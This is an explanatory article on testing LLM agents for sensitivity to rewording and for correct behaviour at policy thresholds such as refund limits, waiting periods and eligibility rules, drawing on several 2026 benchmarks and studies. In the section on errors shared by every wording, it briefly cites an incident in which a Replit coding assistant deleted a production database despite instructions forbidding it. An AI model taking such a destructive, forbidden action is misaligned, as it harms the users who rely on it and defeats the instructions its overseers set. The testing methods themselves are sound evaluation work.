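A tester can reword the customer's request, the policy or a tool's description, but should change only one at a time. Rewording the request shows how the agent handles customers who word the same request differently. Rewording the policy shows whether the agent's behaviour depends on how the shop phrased its rules, which matters whenever somebody edits the prompt. Rewording a tool's description, for example from "issues a refund for an order" to "returns the payment for a purchase", shows whether the agent still picks the right tool.

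In a conversation, the request is spread over several messages. On τ-bench, Rabanser and colleagues therefore reworded the simulated customer's instructions and told the model playing the customer to keep that style in later messages. The whole conversation then takes on the new style, but nobody can check the later messages beforehand.

### Listing the facts that must survive

Before writing any variants, the tester lists the facts that determine the correct outcome under the policy. For the refund rule, these are the order, the amount and the customer's wish for a refund. If the shop gave refunds only within 30 days, the list would also include the purchase date.

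In one example task from Rabanser and colleagues, a customer wants a one-way flight from New York to Seattle on May 20, preferably in economy, leaving after 11 AM, with three checked bags and no insurance. One rewording changes "after 11 AM" to "nothing before 11 AM". A flight at exactly 11:00 fits the new wording but, read strictly, not the old one. If that flight were the cheapest, an agent could correctly book different flights for the two messages.

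A rewording can also keep the correct answer but change how hard it is to find. One question from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that take web searches and several steps of reasoning, asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A variant mentions France and asks directly about Paris, so the agent can skip two of the steps. Variants like this can raise the success rate and so hide losses on other tasks.

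### Generating the variants

| Method | Variant of "Please refund order 1182, which came to $480." | Typical risk |
|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | "Please reimburse me for order 1182, which came to $480." | A near-synonym such as "credit" may mean store credit |
| Change of voice | "I would like order 1182, which came to $480, to be refunded." | In a rule, the passive can drop the person responsible, as in "refunds over $500 must be approved" |
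| Reordering | "Order 1182 came to $480. Please refund it." | Order can express priority, as in "refund it or, failing that, exchange it" |
| Back-translation | "Please give back the money for order 1182, which amounted to $480." | The translation may blur a distinction such as "up to" and "under" |
| Language model | "hi, can i get my money back for 1182? it was $480" | The model may drop, add or guess facts |

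Back-translation means translating the text into another language and back. Gupta also changes the format of dates and replaces calendar dates with relative ones such as "tomorrow". A relative date preserves the meaning only if the agent knows today's date and the test runs on the right day.

Language models produce the most varied rewordings. Rabanser and colleagues used GPT-4o to write their variants and defined four levels of change. The mild level uses synonyms and changes of voice, the medium level reorders information, and the strong level rewrites the text as casual speech. Their main results use the fourth level, "naturalistic", which imitates hurried typing with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. Its instructions also suggest hedges such as "I think" and self-corrections such as "I mean". Real customers write this way, but a hedge can change the request, since "I think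 I'd like a refund" is less definite than "I'd like a refund".

Templates give the tester more control. In *ToolRobustBench*, Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026) used a program to apply fixed templates to tasks with known answers. Each template has a score for how strongly it alters the text, and the program stops if the scores don't rise from light to medium to heavy templates.

### Rewordings that move a rule

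Policies need the most care to paraphrase, because changing one word can move a threshold. The table shows the correct outcome for three order totals under six versions of the refund rule.

| Wording of the rule | $499.99 | $500.00 | $500.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund up to and including $500 without approval | Refund | Refund | Manager |
| Refund at most $500 without approval | Refund | Refund | Manager |
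| Send totals over $500 to a manager | Refund | Refund | Manager |
| Refund up to $500 without approval | Refund | Unclear | Manager |
| Refund totals under $500 without approval | Refund | Manager | Manager |
| Send totals of $500 or more to a manager | Refund | Manager | Manager |

The first three versions are paraphrases of each other. "Up to $500" is ambiguous because some readers would include $500.00 and others would not. If a tester or a language model rewords it as "under $500", the new version excludes $500.00, which this shop includes.

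The mistake changes the correct outcome only when the order is exactly $500.00. A $480 order should be refunded under both versions, so testing with it doesn't reveal the difference. At $500.00, a correct agent refunds the order under one version and refers the request under the other, so the test reports a fault that the agent doesn't have.

Other small words matter too. Changing "per order" to "per request" would permit two $300 refunds on one order. Changing "may refund" to "must refund" would no longer let the agent refer a suspicious request to a manager. Before running the agent, a tester can catch most of these slips by working out what each version of the policy requires at $499.99, $500.00 and $500.01, and for two $300 requests on one order. If any answers differ, the new version is not a paraphrase.

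### Checking the meaning

The simplest check on a reworded request is a program that searches for the order number and the amount. It detects a missing "1182" but not a change from "refund" to "exchange". A more thorough check is to ask someone who hasn't seen the original request to list the facts in the variant, then compare the result with the tester's own list. Another is to check whether the original and the variant imply each other. "Please refund order 1182, which came to $480" implies "Please refund order 1182", but the reverse doesn't hold, so the shorter version has lost information. A language model can carry out the last two checks on thousands of variants, although it may miss the same distinctions as the model that wrote them.

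Rabanser and colleagues generated paraphrases with GPT-4o and relied mainly on its following an instruction to preserve all the original information. They then removed stray formatting and discarded any variant shorter than ten characters. "Please refund my order" has 22 characters, so it would pass that filter even if the original request had included an order number or an amount.

*AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) requires only that the altered task remain solvable, which is a weaker condition than preserving the meaning. If a customer leaves out her order number, the task is still solvable because the agent can ask for the number or look it up. But the agent's correct next step is now to find the number, whereas with the original message it could go straight to the refund.

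### Comparing end states

After running each wording several times from the same starting state, the tester compares the results. Gupta formalises the comparison as an action metamorphic relation. A task consists of a description *d*, a starting state *S*₀, a set of tools and a verifier *v*, which returns 1 if the final state meets the goal and 0 if it doesn't. The relation pairs a change to the description with a requirement on the final states. For a rewording, the usual requirement is

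*v*(*S*_f, *S*₀) = *v*(*S*′_f, *S*₀)

where *S*_f is the final state after the original description and *S*′_f the final state after the reworded one. The relation holds if the agent reaches the goal both times or neither time.

The equation compares only the two verdicts, so it can miss differences between the two databases. If an agent books the wrong flight under one wording and no flight under the other, both verdicts are 0 and the relation holds. A narrow verifier also misses side effects. In one of Gupta's tasks, the agent must book the cheapest flight from London to Paris for a customer named Bob, and the database lists one flight at 300 and another at 500. The verifier checks only that Bob has a confirmed reservation on the cheaper flight, so an agent that books both flights passes.

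Comparing the whole database would expose the second booking, but the tester would then have to exclude fields that legitimately differ between runs, such as timestamps and confirmation numbers.

### Changes that resemble paraphrases

Several benchmarks group rewording with changes that test other abilities. The examples below again start from a request to refund order 1182, which came to $480.

| Change | Altered message | Correct outcome |
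|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "Could I have my money back for order 1182? The total was $480." | Refund order 1182 |
| Distractor | "Please refund order 1182, which came to $480. I still love the lamp I bought in May." | Refund order 1182 |
| Missing information | "Please refund my order." | Find out which order, then apply the rule |
| Contradiction | "Please refund order 1182, but don't send me any money." | Ask what the customer wants |
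| Mid-task correction | "Please refund order 1181. Sorry, I meant 1182." | Refund order 1182 and leave 1181 alone |

Adding a distractor does not change the correct outcome, so the tester can still use an invariance relation. But a failure shows that the agent could not ignore irrelevant text, which is a different weakness from depending on the phrasing. Mid-task corrections can also lead to the same end state as the original request, and they catch agents that act on the first order number the customer gives before the customer has finished.

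Missing information and contradictions undermine the comparison more seriously. A correct agent may end its turn with a question, and whether it pays the refund then depends on the customer's answer. Counting that question as a mismatch with the original run would penalise the agent for being careful.

### How far success rates fall

Gupta's experiment uses 20 tasks, five each in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. The first level of changes is close to pure rewording, with synonyms, different date formats and reordered constraints in the task descriptions. The second level adds distractors, mid-task corrections and paraphrases. Between the original descriptions and the second level, the success rate fell from 96.9% to 88.1% with Gemini 2.0 Flash and from 95.0% to 88.8% with GPT-4o, both old models.

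Gupta reports that the steepest part of the fall came at the first level, so wording may have caused some of the decline. It is less clear what the second level included, because the formal definitions in *ReliabilityBench* reserve paraphrases and corrections for a third level, which Gupta did not run, while the description of the experiment places them in the second. The 160 runs behind each percentage also include some in which the benchmark deliberately made tools fail. Tools failed at the same rate in the original and altered tasks, but the results still reflect both how well agents recovered from broken tools and how well they understood the request.

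The benchmark also compares ReAct agents, which alternate between reasoning and tool calls, with Reflexion agents, which add a step to review their failures. Gupta concludes that the simpler ReAct agents withstand the changes better. On Gemini 2.0 Flash, the percentages work out to a fall from 78 to 72 successes in 80 runs for ReAct and from 77 to 69 for Reflexion. Reflexion lost two more runs than ReAct, a difference that chance could easily explain.

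Rabanser and colleagues give a more current picture, since their 15 models include GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They used 165 GAIA questions and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, leaving out 24 other airline tasks in which earlier researchers had found errors. Their score for prompt robustness is

*R* = min(*A*_para / *A*₀, 1)

where *A*₀ is the success rate with the original instructions and *A*_para the success rate with the paraphrases. If an agent drops from 80% to 72%, *R* is 0.9.

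Rewording the airline tasks had little effect on most of the leading models, whose scores stayed close to 1. The same kind of rewording on GAIA caused pronounced drops for several models. The newest models generally did somewhat better than older ones, but scores still varied widely. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the airline tools allow only a few sensible sequences of calls, which limits the harm from a slight misreading, whereas on GAIA an agent that reads the question differently may run different web searches. They did not test this explanation.

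The airline result is the more relevant of the two for a refund agent, and it is mildly reassuring. But with 26 tasks, one task that fails under every paraphrase lowers the success rate by only 3.8 percentage points. A wording problem that affects only one kind of request would barely change the rate, and would not change it at all if none of the 26 tasks involved that kind of request.

### What the ratio hides

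Because *R* compares two totals, gains and losses cancel out. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks once with each wording:

| | Succeeds with the paraphrase | Fails with the paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds with the original | 50 | 10 |
| Fails with the original | 10 | 30 |

The agent solves 60 tasks with the original wording and 60 with the paraphrase, so *R* = 60/60 = 1, even though the outcome changes on 20 tasks. In general, if *b* of the *N* tasks succeed only with the original and *c* only with the paraphrase, the success rate changes by (*c* − *b*)/*N*, while the share of tasks with a different outcome is (*b* + *c*)/*N*. The ratio depends on the first quantity and does not measure the second. Testers can avoid this problem by reporting *b* and *c* separately and comparing them with the changes between repeated runs of the original.

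The cap at 1 introduces a bias in the other direction. If the wording had no effect, but chance moved the measured ratio to 0.95 in half of all experiments and 1.05 in the other half, the cap would reduce 1.05 to 1. The average score would then be 0.975, and the agent would seem slightly sensitive to wording. Averaging over more runs shrinks this bias.

Dividing by *A*₀ also makes equal losses look unequal. A fall from 90% to 80% gives 0.89 and a fall from 50% to 40% gives 0.80, although both agents lost ten tasks in a hundred. A shop that wants to know how many customers would be affected needs the difference in percentage points.

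Averaging over several paraphrases also hides whether the agent fails on the same tasks under each one. Suppose an agent solves 90 of 100 tasks under each of five wordings. The average is 90% whether it fails the same ten tasks every time or a different ten under each wording, but it solves 90 tasks under all five wordings in the first case and only 50 in the second. The share of tasks solved under every wording distinguishes the two cases, though chance failures also lower this share.

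### Similar text and correct answers

A study can measure how much the text of an answer changes instead of using success rates. In *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI*, de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 19 problems in science, mathematics and economics. They presented each problem in eight forms: unchanged, paraphrased, reordered, expanded, shortened, set in an academic context, set in a business context, and with an added contrast to another scenario or a common misconception. Although the title refers to agents, the models used no tools. Each model wrote one solution per version, at a setting that leaves word choice partly random.

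The researchers scored each solution by its similarity to a reference solution. They converted both into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and computed the cosine of the angle between them. A cosine near 1 means the two texts are similar. They counted a model as stable on a version of a problem if its score differed by less than 0.05 from its score on the original.

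Qwen3-30B, the most stable model, met this standard in 79.6% of the 152 combinations of problem and form. The larger Qwen3-235B met it in 69.7%, and de Zarzà and colleagues conclude that bigger models are less robust. Their results for the other families don't support this conclusion. The larger gpt-oss model was stable in 64.5% of combinations and the smaller one in 27.0%. The larger Hermes model was also stable more often than the smaller one (67.1% against 50.7%), although its scores changed more on average.

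The measure is a bigger problem. "The agent should refund $480" and "the agent should not refund $480" are likely to have similar embeddings, because they share almost all their words. A correct solution that uses an unusual method may score low. Stability also doesn't imply quality, since Qwen3-30B averaged only 0.514, against 0.667 for the smaller Hermes model. The researchers also limited answers to 1,024 tokens, which may have cut off models that reason at length and made their scores erratic.

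Among the eight forms, the academic and business settings made little difference to most models, and the more robust models also changed little when the problem was only paraphrased. Adding a contrast lowered every model's average score, by 0.088 to 0.449. De Zarzà and colleagues acknowledge that this change does not strictly preserve meaning and call it a control. The contrast works like a distractor, so the largest effect in the study comes from added content.

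### Altered requests and altered tools

ToolRobustBench allows a broader comparison because Zheng and colleagues changed four parts of the same tool-calling tasks. Seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini, had to choose among 16 tools and supply the right arguments. A program checked each call, or the model's interpretation of the result if the change came after the call.

| Part changed | Example of a change | Average success |
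|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 97.9% |
| Tool names and descriptions | A description that avoids the words of the original | 91.8% |
| The user's request | Indirect wording, missing details, distractors, contradictions | 77.3% |
| Feedback about the tool's status | A timeout after part of the answer | 68.8% |
| The tool's output | Missing, outdated or competing results | 45.5% |

Some of the cleanest evidence on rewording comes from tool descriptions. When the templates rewrote only the descriptions, the models succeeded in 92.7% of cases, about five percentage points below their rate on the unchanged tasks. Most failures after changes to names or descriptions were calls to the wrong tool. In a follow-up with GPT-5.4 mini, adding plain aliases next to the altered names raised successes from 21 out of 30 to all 30.

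The 77.3% success rate for altered requests covers four types of change, and only one of them, indirectness, consists of rewording, so it doesn't isolate the effect of paraphrase. Distraction lowered success the most. Even if indirect wording had not lowered success, an average of about 70% on the other three types would have produced the same figure. Success also depended on how heavily the requests were altered. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded on 97.4% of lightly altered requests and 51.0% of heavily altered ones.

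AgentNoiseBench, by Wang and colleagues, tests five kinds of user noise: ambiguity, inconsistency, redundant information, changes of topic and "boundary probing", meaning questions at the limits of the agent's knowledge. It does not include plain rewording. A language model altered the users' messages, following instructions that the researchers had tuned to lower a strong reference agent's performance as much as possible, so the messages are harder than those most customers would write.

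Wang and colleagues found that the average success rate on tau2-bench over 25 model settings fell from 64% to 56% with noisy users and to 42% with noisy tools. GPT-5.2 fell from 81% to 72% with noisy users and to 61% with noisy tools. Among the changes to user messages, contradictory instructions lowered success the most, while ambiguity had a limited effect. The paper's headline figure, an average drop of 20.8%, covers user noise and tool noise together. Wang and colleagues caution that the simulated user is hard to control, which may have weakened the user noise.

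Both benchmarks found that altered tools do more harm than altered requests. Rabanser and colleagues found the opposite pattern. Their models coped well with tool failures, yet some of them stumbled over rewording, which the paper calls counterintuitive. The designs probably explain much of the disagreement. Rabanser and colleagues made 20% of tool calls fail at first, but in their pseudocode the software then retries up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success. A failure therefore reaches the agent in only

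0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 2.1%

of calls. Their other changes to the tools altered names and formats but kept the facts. Zheng and colleagues and Wang and colleagues removed or falsified the facts themselves, sometimes beyond repair. When a person tried to recover answers from 20 of the most heavily depleted tool outputs in ToolRobustBench, at least part of the answer was recoverable in only seven. The low score for altered outputs thus partly reflects tasks that nobody could have solved from those outputs.

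### Errors that every wording shares

Suppose a shop tests the agent with the $450 limit on 100 refund requests, ten of them for totals above $450 and up to $500. Under every wording, the agent wrongly refers those ten and handles the other 90 correctly. Its robustness score, which divides one success rate by the other, is therefore 90/90 = 1. The 90% success rate shows that something is wrong, but the robustness score does not.

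None of the five studies tested its rewordings with amounts both above and below a limit. Their success rates are therefore weak evidence about faults that appear only when a particular wording and a particular amount occur together, such as an agent that pays any amount, even one over the limit, when the customer writes "reimburse".

None of them reworded the agent's policy while keeping the rest of the task fixed, either. Rabanser and colleagues discuss an incident in which a coding assistant from the company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions that forbade it. They argue that rephrasing the instructions would have revealed whether the prohibition held. This works if the assistant obeys some wordings and ignores others. If it ignores them all, its behaviour is consistent across wordings, so the tester has to check whether it deleted the database.

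## Threshold experiments: the exact value and its neighbours

A boundary test can catch an error that the agent makes however the request is worded, but only if the tester reads the rule correctly and chooses values at which a mistake would show.

### From a written rule to test values

For the refund rule, the derivation takes four steps.

1. Find the condition. It compares a quantity, the total refunded on one order, with a threshold of $500.
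2. Settle equality. "Up to and including" puts exactly $500.00 on the refund side.
3. Choose the smallest meaningful step. The shop pays in whole cents, so the step is $0.01.
4. Write down the required outcome at the threshold, one step below it and one step above it.

Tests spaced further apart can miss errors. If the limit is $500 and the tests use $490, $500 and $510, an agent that pays everything up to $505 would pass.

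The test below the limit can look redundant. If an agent pays up to some amount and refers everything above it, correct outcomes at $500.00 and $500.01 already show that it switches in the right place. But a mistaken comparison need not produce such regular behaviour:

| Condition for paying | $499.99 | $500.00 | $500.01 | Fails at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total ≤ 500 (correct) | Refund | Refund | Manager | |
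| Total < 500 | Refund | Manager | Manager | $500.00 |
| Total = 500 | Manager | Refund | Manager | $499.99 |
| Total ≥ 500 | Manager | Refund | Refund | $499.99 and $500.01 |
| Total ≠ 500 | Refund | Manager | Refund | $500.00 and $500.01 |
| Total > 500 | Manager | Manager | Refund | All three |

Only the test at $499.99 catches an agent that pays when the total equals 500 and at no other time. This error is more likely in a tool's code than in a language model's reading of a sentence, but the tester is checking the code too.

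The database has to contain an order with the exact total. If the customer's message mentions $500.00 but the record shows $512.40, a careful agent will go by the record, and the test no longer checks what the agent does at the limit. The order must also satisfy every other rule. A $500.00 order outside the return window should get no refund, however the agent interprets the limit.

### When the rule leaves equality open

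"Refund up to $500 without approval" is unclear at exactly $500.00, but the rest of the policy may clarify it. If the managers' guide covers "refunds above $500", the two texts together let the agent refund $500.00 without approval. If the prompt allows a $500.00 refund but the refund tool blocks it, no agent can satisfy both, so the shop has to correct one of them.

If the texts don't help, whoever is responsible for the rule has to decide. Until then, the tester can still use $499.99 and $500.01, where both readings require the same outcome. The tester can also run the $500.00 test without marking the agent right or wrong, and the results are worth keeping. An agent that pays in 12 of 20 runs and refers the other eight treats customers with identical orders differently, which gives the shop a reason to fix the wording.

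### Units, rounding and time zones

A refund tool may expect amounts in cents, so $500 is entered as 50,000. An agent that passes 500 pays the customer $5.00. A shop that also sells in Canada has to decide whether the limit on a Canadian order is 500 Canadian dollars or the equivalent of 500 US dollars and, if it is the equivalent, which day's exchange rate to use. The threshold to test depends on these decisions.

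Rounding can move a total across the limit. A 15% discount on $588.24 leaves $500.004, which is over the $500 limit, but rounded to the cent the total is $500.00 and the agent may refund it. Since the customer paid $500.00, rounding first is the natural reading, and the tester should record it in the expected outcome.

The date of a purchase can depend on the time zone. Suppose the shop accepts returns within 30 days, and a customer in New York buys a lamp at 11:30 p.m. on June 1. In UTC, the reference time that many databases use, it is already June 2. The last day for a return is therefore July 1 in New York time but July 2 in UTC. If she asks for a refund on the morning of July 2, she is late by New York time and on time by UTC. A test with a purchase at noon, when the date is the same in both time zones, would miss this difference.

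### Running totals and earlier events

When a limit applies to a running total, the tester has to choose requests that bring the total to the limit or just to either side of it. If the limit is $500.00 and the customer has already received $300.00 on an order, the useful second requests are $199.99, $200.00 and $200.01. After refunds of *r*, the threshold for the next request is 500 − *r*. The tester also has to decide which refunds count toward *r*. A refund that the bank rejected shouldn't count, because the customer never got the money.

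Some thresholds are counts, so neighbouring values differ by one. Lin and colleagues describe a bank agent that may change an account only after the user correctly gives two of four details (date of birth, email, phone number and address). With one correct detail the agent must not make the change, and with two or three it may. A user who gives one correct and one wrong detail is still below the threshold, and this case catches an agent that counts details without checking them.

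The same bank lets its agent raise a card's daily cash limit only once in 24 hours. Suppose the agent raises the limit on one card at 14:00:00 on March 2, 2026, and the system records times to the second. The wording leaves open whether the agent can raise it again exactly 24 hours later, so suppose the bank decides to allow it.

| Next request | Expected outcome | Mistake it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
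| Monday 14:05:00 | Refuse | Ignoring the rule |
| Monday 14:05:00, for a different card | Raise | Applying the rule to the customer, not the card |
| Tuesday 00:30:00 | Refuse | Counting calendar days |
| Tuesday 13:59:59 | Refuse | Ending the waiting period too early |
| Tuesday 14:00:00 | Raise | Requiring more than 24 hours |
| Tuesday 14:00:01 | Raise | Ending the waiting period too late |

Each row starts from the same state, with only Monday's increase on record. Other histories need their own tests. If Monday's attempt failed because the tool returned an error, no increase took place, and a request at 14:05 should succeed. A refusal on Tuesday at 13:00 shouldn't restart the waiting period. And if the agent raises the limit again on Tuesday at 14:00:01, it must refuse a request on Wednesday at 13:00, although 47 hours have passed since Monday's increase.

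Clock changes add another case. New York moves its clocks forward early on Sunday, March 8, 2026. After an increase at 14:00 on Saturday, only 23 hours have passed by 14:00 on Sunday, so the agent must refuse until 15:00.

None of these tests works reliably on a real clock. A message sent at 13:59:58 may lead to a tool call at 14:00:03, after the agent has read it and looked up the card. The tester should control the time the agent's tools report, and the bank has to decide whether the time of the message or of the tool call counts.

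### Contrast sets

Researchers tested models with small edits that cross a decision boundary before LLM agents became common. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* that dataset builders slightly edit test examples so that the correct label changes. In one example, a model judges whether a sentence about two dogs is true of the photographs it sees. Changing "two" to "three" or "dogs" to "cats" makes the sentence false.

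Their reason was that ordinary test sets have gaps that let a crude rule score well. If 95% of a shop's orders are below $500, an agent that pays every refund is right at least 95% of the time. To expose such rules, Gardner and colleagues measure contrast consistency, which credits a model only if it gets every example in a set right. On $499.99, $500.00 and $500.01, the agent that pays every refund gets two out of three right, but its contrast consistency is zero.

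Gardner and colleagues built contrast sets for ten datasets, and the performance of models at the time fell by up to 25% on them. Experts wrote the edits by hand, without targeting a particular model's weaknesses, and one person could produce roughly 1,000 examples in about a week. Gardner and colleagues doubted that software could write these edits, because moving an example across a boundary usually requires a model that can already perform the task. Edits that cross a numeric limit are easier to automate, since arithmetic gives the new label.

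Gardner and colleagues distinguish contrast sets from adversarial examples, which alter an input so that the model's answer changes but the correct answer doesn't. They also warn that a contrast set can show that a model's boundary is in the wrong place, but passing one doesn't confirm that the boundary is right, because nobody can label every nearby input.

### When stating the limit changes the estimate

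The refund agent reads the order total from a database and only has to compare it with $500. Other rules apply a limit to something the agent must estimate, such as the cost of repairing a damaged item. Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026) found in *When Policies Change Probabilities* that the limit itself can influence the estimate.

Four models reviewed patches, which are proposed changes to a program's code. The 720 patches included two for each of 360 reported issues in Python projects, one that had passed automated tests and one that had failed. In the main comparison, the model received the issue, the patch, the surrounding code and a signal reading "warning" or "clear". It then estimated the probability that the patch would fail and decided whether to accept it.

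The decision rule depended on the cost of mistakes. If accepting a failing patch costs *C*_FA and rejecting a passing patch costs *C*_FR, the reviewer should reject when the probability of failure *p* satisfies

*p* ≥ *C*_FR / (*C*_FA + *C*_FR)

The threshold is 0.5 when the two errors cost the same. It falls to 1/11 (about 0.091) when accepting a failing patch costs ten times as much as rejecting a working one, and to 1/21 (about 0.048) when it costs twenty times as much. The prompt stated the costs and the threshold and told the reviewer to reject if the probability of failure equalled the threshold. Only these lines changed within each matched pair of calls. A different threshold can justify a different decision, but the reviewer's probability estimate should stay the same because the patch and the evidence are the same.

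The researchers first checked that the models responded to relevant information. Lowering the stated overall failure rate from 50% to 10% reduced the average reported probability by 9 to 24 percentage points, depending on the model. Then they raised the penalty for accepting a failing patch to ten times the penalty for rejecting a good one. Across 400 matched pairs per model, the reported probabilities moved by an average of 13.6 to 16.9 points, although the patches were unchanged.

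Some of that movement would have happened even if the prompt had not changed. As a control, Kudum and colleagues repeated calls with identical prompts on 40 cases per model and compared the movement between those calls with the original movement on the same cases.

| Model | Change with the new costs and limit | Change with the same prompt | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 17.4 points | 15.4 points | 2.0 (−2.7 to 6.6) |
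| Grok-4.3 | 9.0 points | 5.2 points | 3.8 (1.3 to 6.6) |
| Mistral-medium-3.5 | 11.4 points | 4.6 points | 6.8 (4.7 to 9.5) |
| GPT-5.5 (through Codex) | 15.4 points | 10.5 points | 4.9 (2.9 to 6.9) |

For every model except Mistral, more than half of the movement also appeared when nothing changed. DeepSeek's excess over that baseline could be zero. The effect of the new lines is therefore real for three models, but much smaller than the headline figures.

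Mistral often gave the exact threshold printed in its prompt as its probability. In 80 equal-cost calls with a "clear" signal, it never gave the figure for 1/11. In the 80 matched calls whose prompts printed that figure as the threshold, it did so 37 times. When the prompt switched to printing the threshold for twenty-fold costs, Mistral's exact reports of that figure rose from 1 in 40 calls to 18 in 40. The prompts printed these thresholds to 12 decimal places, so coincidence is not a plausible explanation. DeepSeek reported the printed thresholds once in 80 calls and four times in 40, and the other two models never did.

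Mistral rejected the patch in all of these cases, as the instructions required when the value equalled the threshold. Kudum and colleagues could not tell whether the model copied the number, drifted towards it, or decided to reject and then picked a number to match. They also changed the costs and the threshold together, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered.

This can mislead a tester who studies how a model behaves exactly at the limit by collecting the cases in which its estimate equals the limit. Mistral's 37 reports look like 37 such cases, all handled correctly, but in most or all of them the estimate equals the limit only because the prompt mentioned the limit.

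Checking that the decision follows from the estimate doesn't help either. Under the ten-to-one rule, GPT-5.5's decisions agreed with its own probabilities in 96.8% of calls, yet they had the highest average loss of all, at 3.74 per issue. Rejecting every patch would have given a loss of 1. Kudum and colleagues then applied the same threshold to the probabilities GPT-5.5 had given under equal penalties, and the loss fell to 1.08. The resulting reviewer is hardly useful, since it accepted only 1.5% of patches, but the drop shows how much of the loss came from the estimates.

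It is safer to request the estimate in a call that doesn't mention the limit and do the comparison in ordinary code. To check whether an existing agent has the problem, a tester can show it the same damaged lamp several times with a $300 limit in the prompt and several times with a $500 limit, then compare the repair estimates. The code can also go wrong when a value equals the limit. The printed value 0.090909090909 is slightly less than 1/11, so a program that used the unrounded fraction would accept a patch that should be rejected under the written instruction. Kudum and colleagues used the exact printed decimals because comparing with a binary approximation would have changed 66 of Mistral's decisions.

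### Why tests of the main condition miss exceptions

Many rules have exceptions, and some exceptions have exceptions of their own. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested models on an invented law for spacecraft crews. Applicants need at least 500 flight hours and a pilot's licence. People aged 60 or over are exempt from this requirement, except on orbital missions. Anyone with at least 1,000 flight hours is always exempt. An applicant satisfies this part of the law if

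*A* or (*B* and not *C*) or *D*

where *A* means 500 hours and a licence, *B* means aged 60 or over, *C* means an orbital mission and *D* means 1,000 hours.

A tester who tries 499, 500 and 501 hours on a 30-year-old with a licence learns whether the model handles *A*. A model that had never heard of the exemptions would pass. Each limit needs a test in which it alone decides the outcome:

| Limit | Applicant (suborbital mission) | One below | At the limit | One above |
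|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 hours | Aged 30, licence | Not eligible | Eligible | Eligible |
| Age 60 | 100 hours, no licence | Not eligible | Eligible | Eligible |
| 1,000 hours | Aged 30, no licence | Not eligible | Eligible | Eligible |
| 1,000 hours | Aged 30, licence | Eligible | Eligible | Eligible |

The last row uses the right numbers but doesn't test a threshold, because an applicant with 999 hours and a licence already qualifies under the main condition. Repeating the age tests for an orbital mission, where all three applicants should fail, checks the exception to the exception.

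Simpson and colleagues gave eight models the text of the rules and an applicant's details as labelled values, and asked whether the applicant was eligible. The models used no tools. Of the 225 cases, 99 covered two requirements for British citizenship, 68 covered the spacecraft law and 58 covered an insurance policy for construction projects. Not every model was tested on every set. The researchers took the majority answer from three runs.

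In March 2026, GPT-5.4 answered all 68 spacecraft cases correctly, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 62, Claude Opus 4.6 answered 61 and GPT-5-mini answered 51. Every error was the rejection of an eligible applicant. In every run, both Claude models rejected a 59-year-old with exactly 1,000 hours and no licence, apparently because they tied the exemption for experience to age. Opus 4.6 also rejected a 60-year-old with 999 hours and a licence applying for an orbital mission, although that applicant met the main condition and needed no exemption. When the researchers ran Opus 4.6 ten times on each of the seven cases it had failed, it got none of the 70 answers right.

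Boundary cases alone can give a misleading estimate of accuracy. On the English-language requirement, which offers several routes to qualify, GPT-5-nano, the cheapest model, answered six of the seven boundary cases correctly (86%) but only 21 of all 43 cases (49%).

A few errors did occur at or near a limit. The insurance policy covers a certain kind of damage from design defects only on projects worth at least £500 million. In March, GPT-5.4 wrongly denied cover at exactly £500 million and correctly granted it at £800 million, as if the policy required more than £500 million. In a later set of 20 harder cases, Claude Opus 4.7 failed on a £499 million project whose defect was in the workmanship, to which the £500 million limit doesn't apply. A number close to a limit may mislead a model even when the limit doesn't apply, so this is worth testing separately.

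Simpson and colleagues also tried to correct Opus 4.6's errors with a prompt that told it to evaluate each exemption independently. Wrong refusals fell from seven to four, but the model now accepted 20 ineligible applicants, including some with 499 flight hours. The change was meant to fix how the model handled exemptions, but it made the model misapply the main limit, which is a good reason to rerun the threshold tests after every prompt edit.

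The results can change quickly, even when the model name and prompt stay the same. In April, Opus 4.6 answered 67 of the 68 spacecraft cases correctly, Sonnet 4.6 fell to 60, and GPT-5.4 no longer failed at £500 million. The researchers also withdrew an earlier claim that GPT-5.4 did worse with less reasoning, because they couldn't reproduce it. They work for Aethis, which makes the rule engine they compare with the models, and the engine's perfect score means that it agreed with rules its makers had encoded. The researchers wrote some of the spacecraft cases after seeing where models failed, so the error rates are weak evidence of how models perform in ordinary applications. The individual errors are more informative, since anyone can check them against the text.

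Steenhuis and Westermann (2024), in *Getting in the Door*, had eight models decide whether tenants qualified for free legal help, using the unedited intake rules of three programs in Missouri. One program took disputes over security deposits only if they involved more than $300. GPT-4-turbo, the best of the models, overlooked this requirement altogether. "More than $300" excludes $300 itself, so a tester would expect a refusal at $300.00 and none on this ground at $300.01. If the tenant hasn't given an amount, the model should ask.

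The tester can also misread a rule. GPT-4-turbo disagreed with Steenhuis and Westermann's answers in nine of 48 cases, and they decided that the model was right in two of them. They had overlooked that a risk of eviction was enough to qualify in one city.

### Direct experiments on agents

Few published experiments appear to give a tool-using agent a value exactly at a limit in its policy and report those results separately. The code reviewers and the eligibility models each gave a single answer without calling tools. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) also tests models rather than agents following a policy. It scores whether they solve valid engineering problems and reject flawed ones, some of which exceed a limit by less than 2%. According to the study, a model can print a number close to the limit without recognising a small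 violation. An agent's mention of "$500" in its reply is equally weak evidence that it applied the rule.

Tools such as AdaT² and AgentEval, which *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) introduced, automatically generate boundary tests for agents. Many of the boundaries they test aren't numeric, such as whether the customer has confirmed a booking, so their overall results don't show how often agents fail at exact values.

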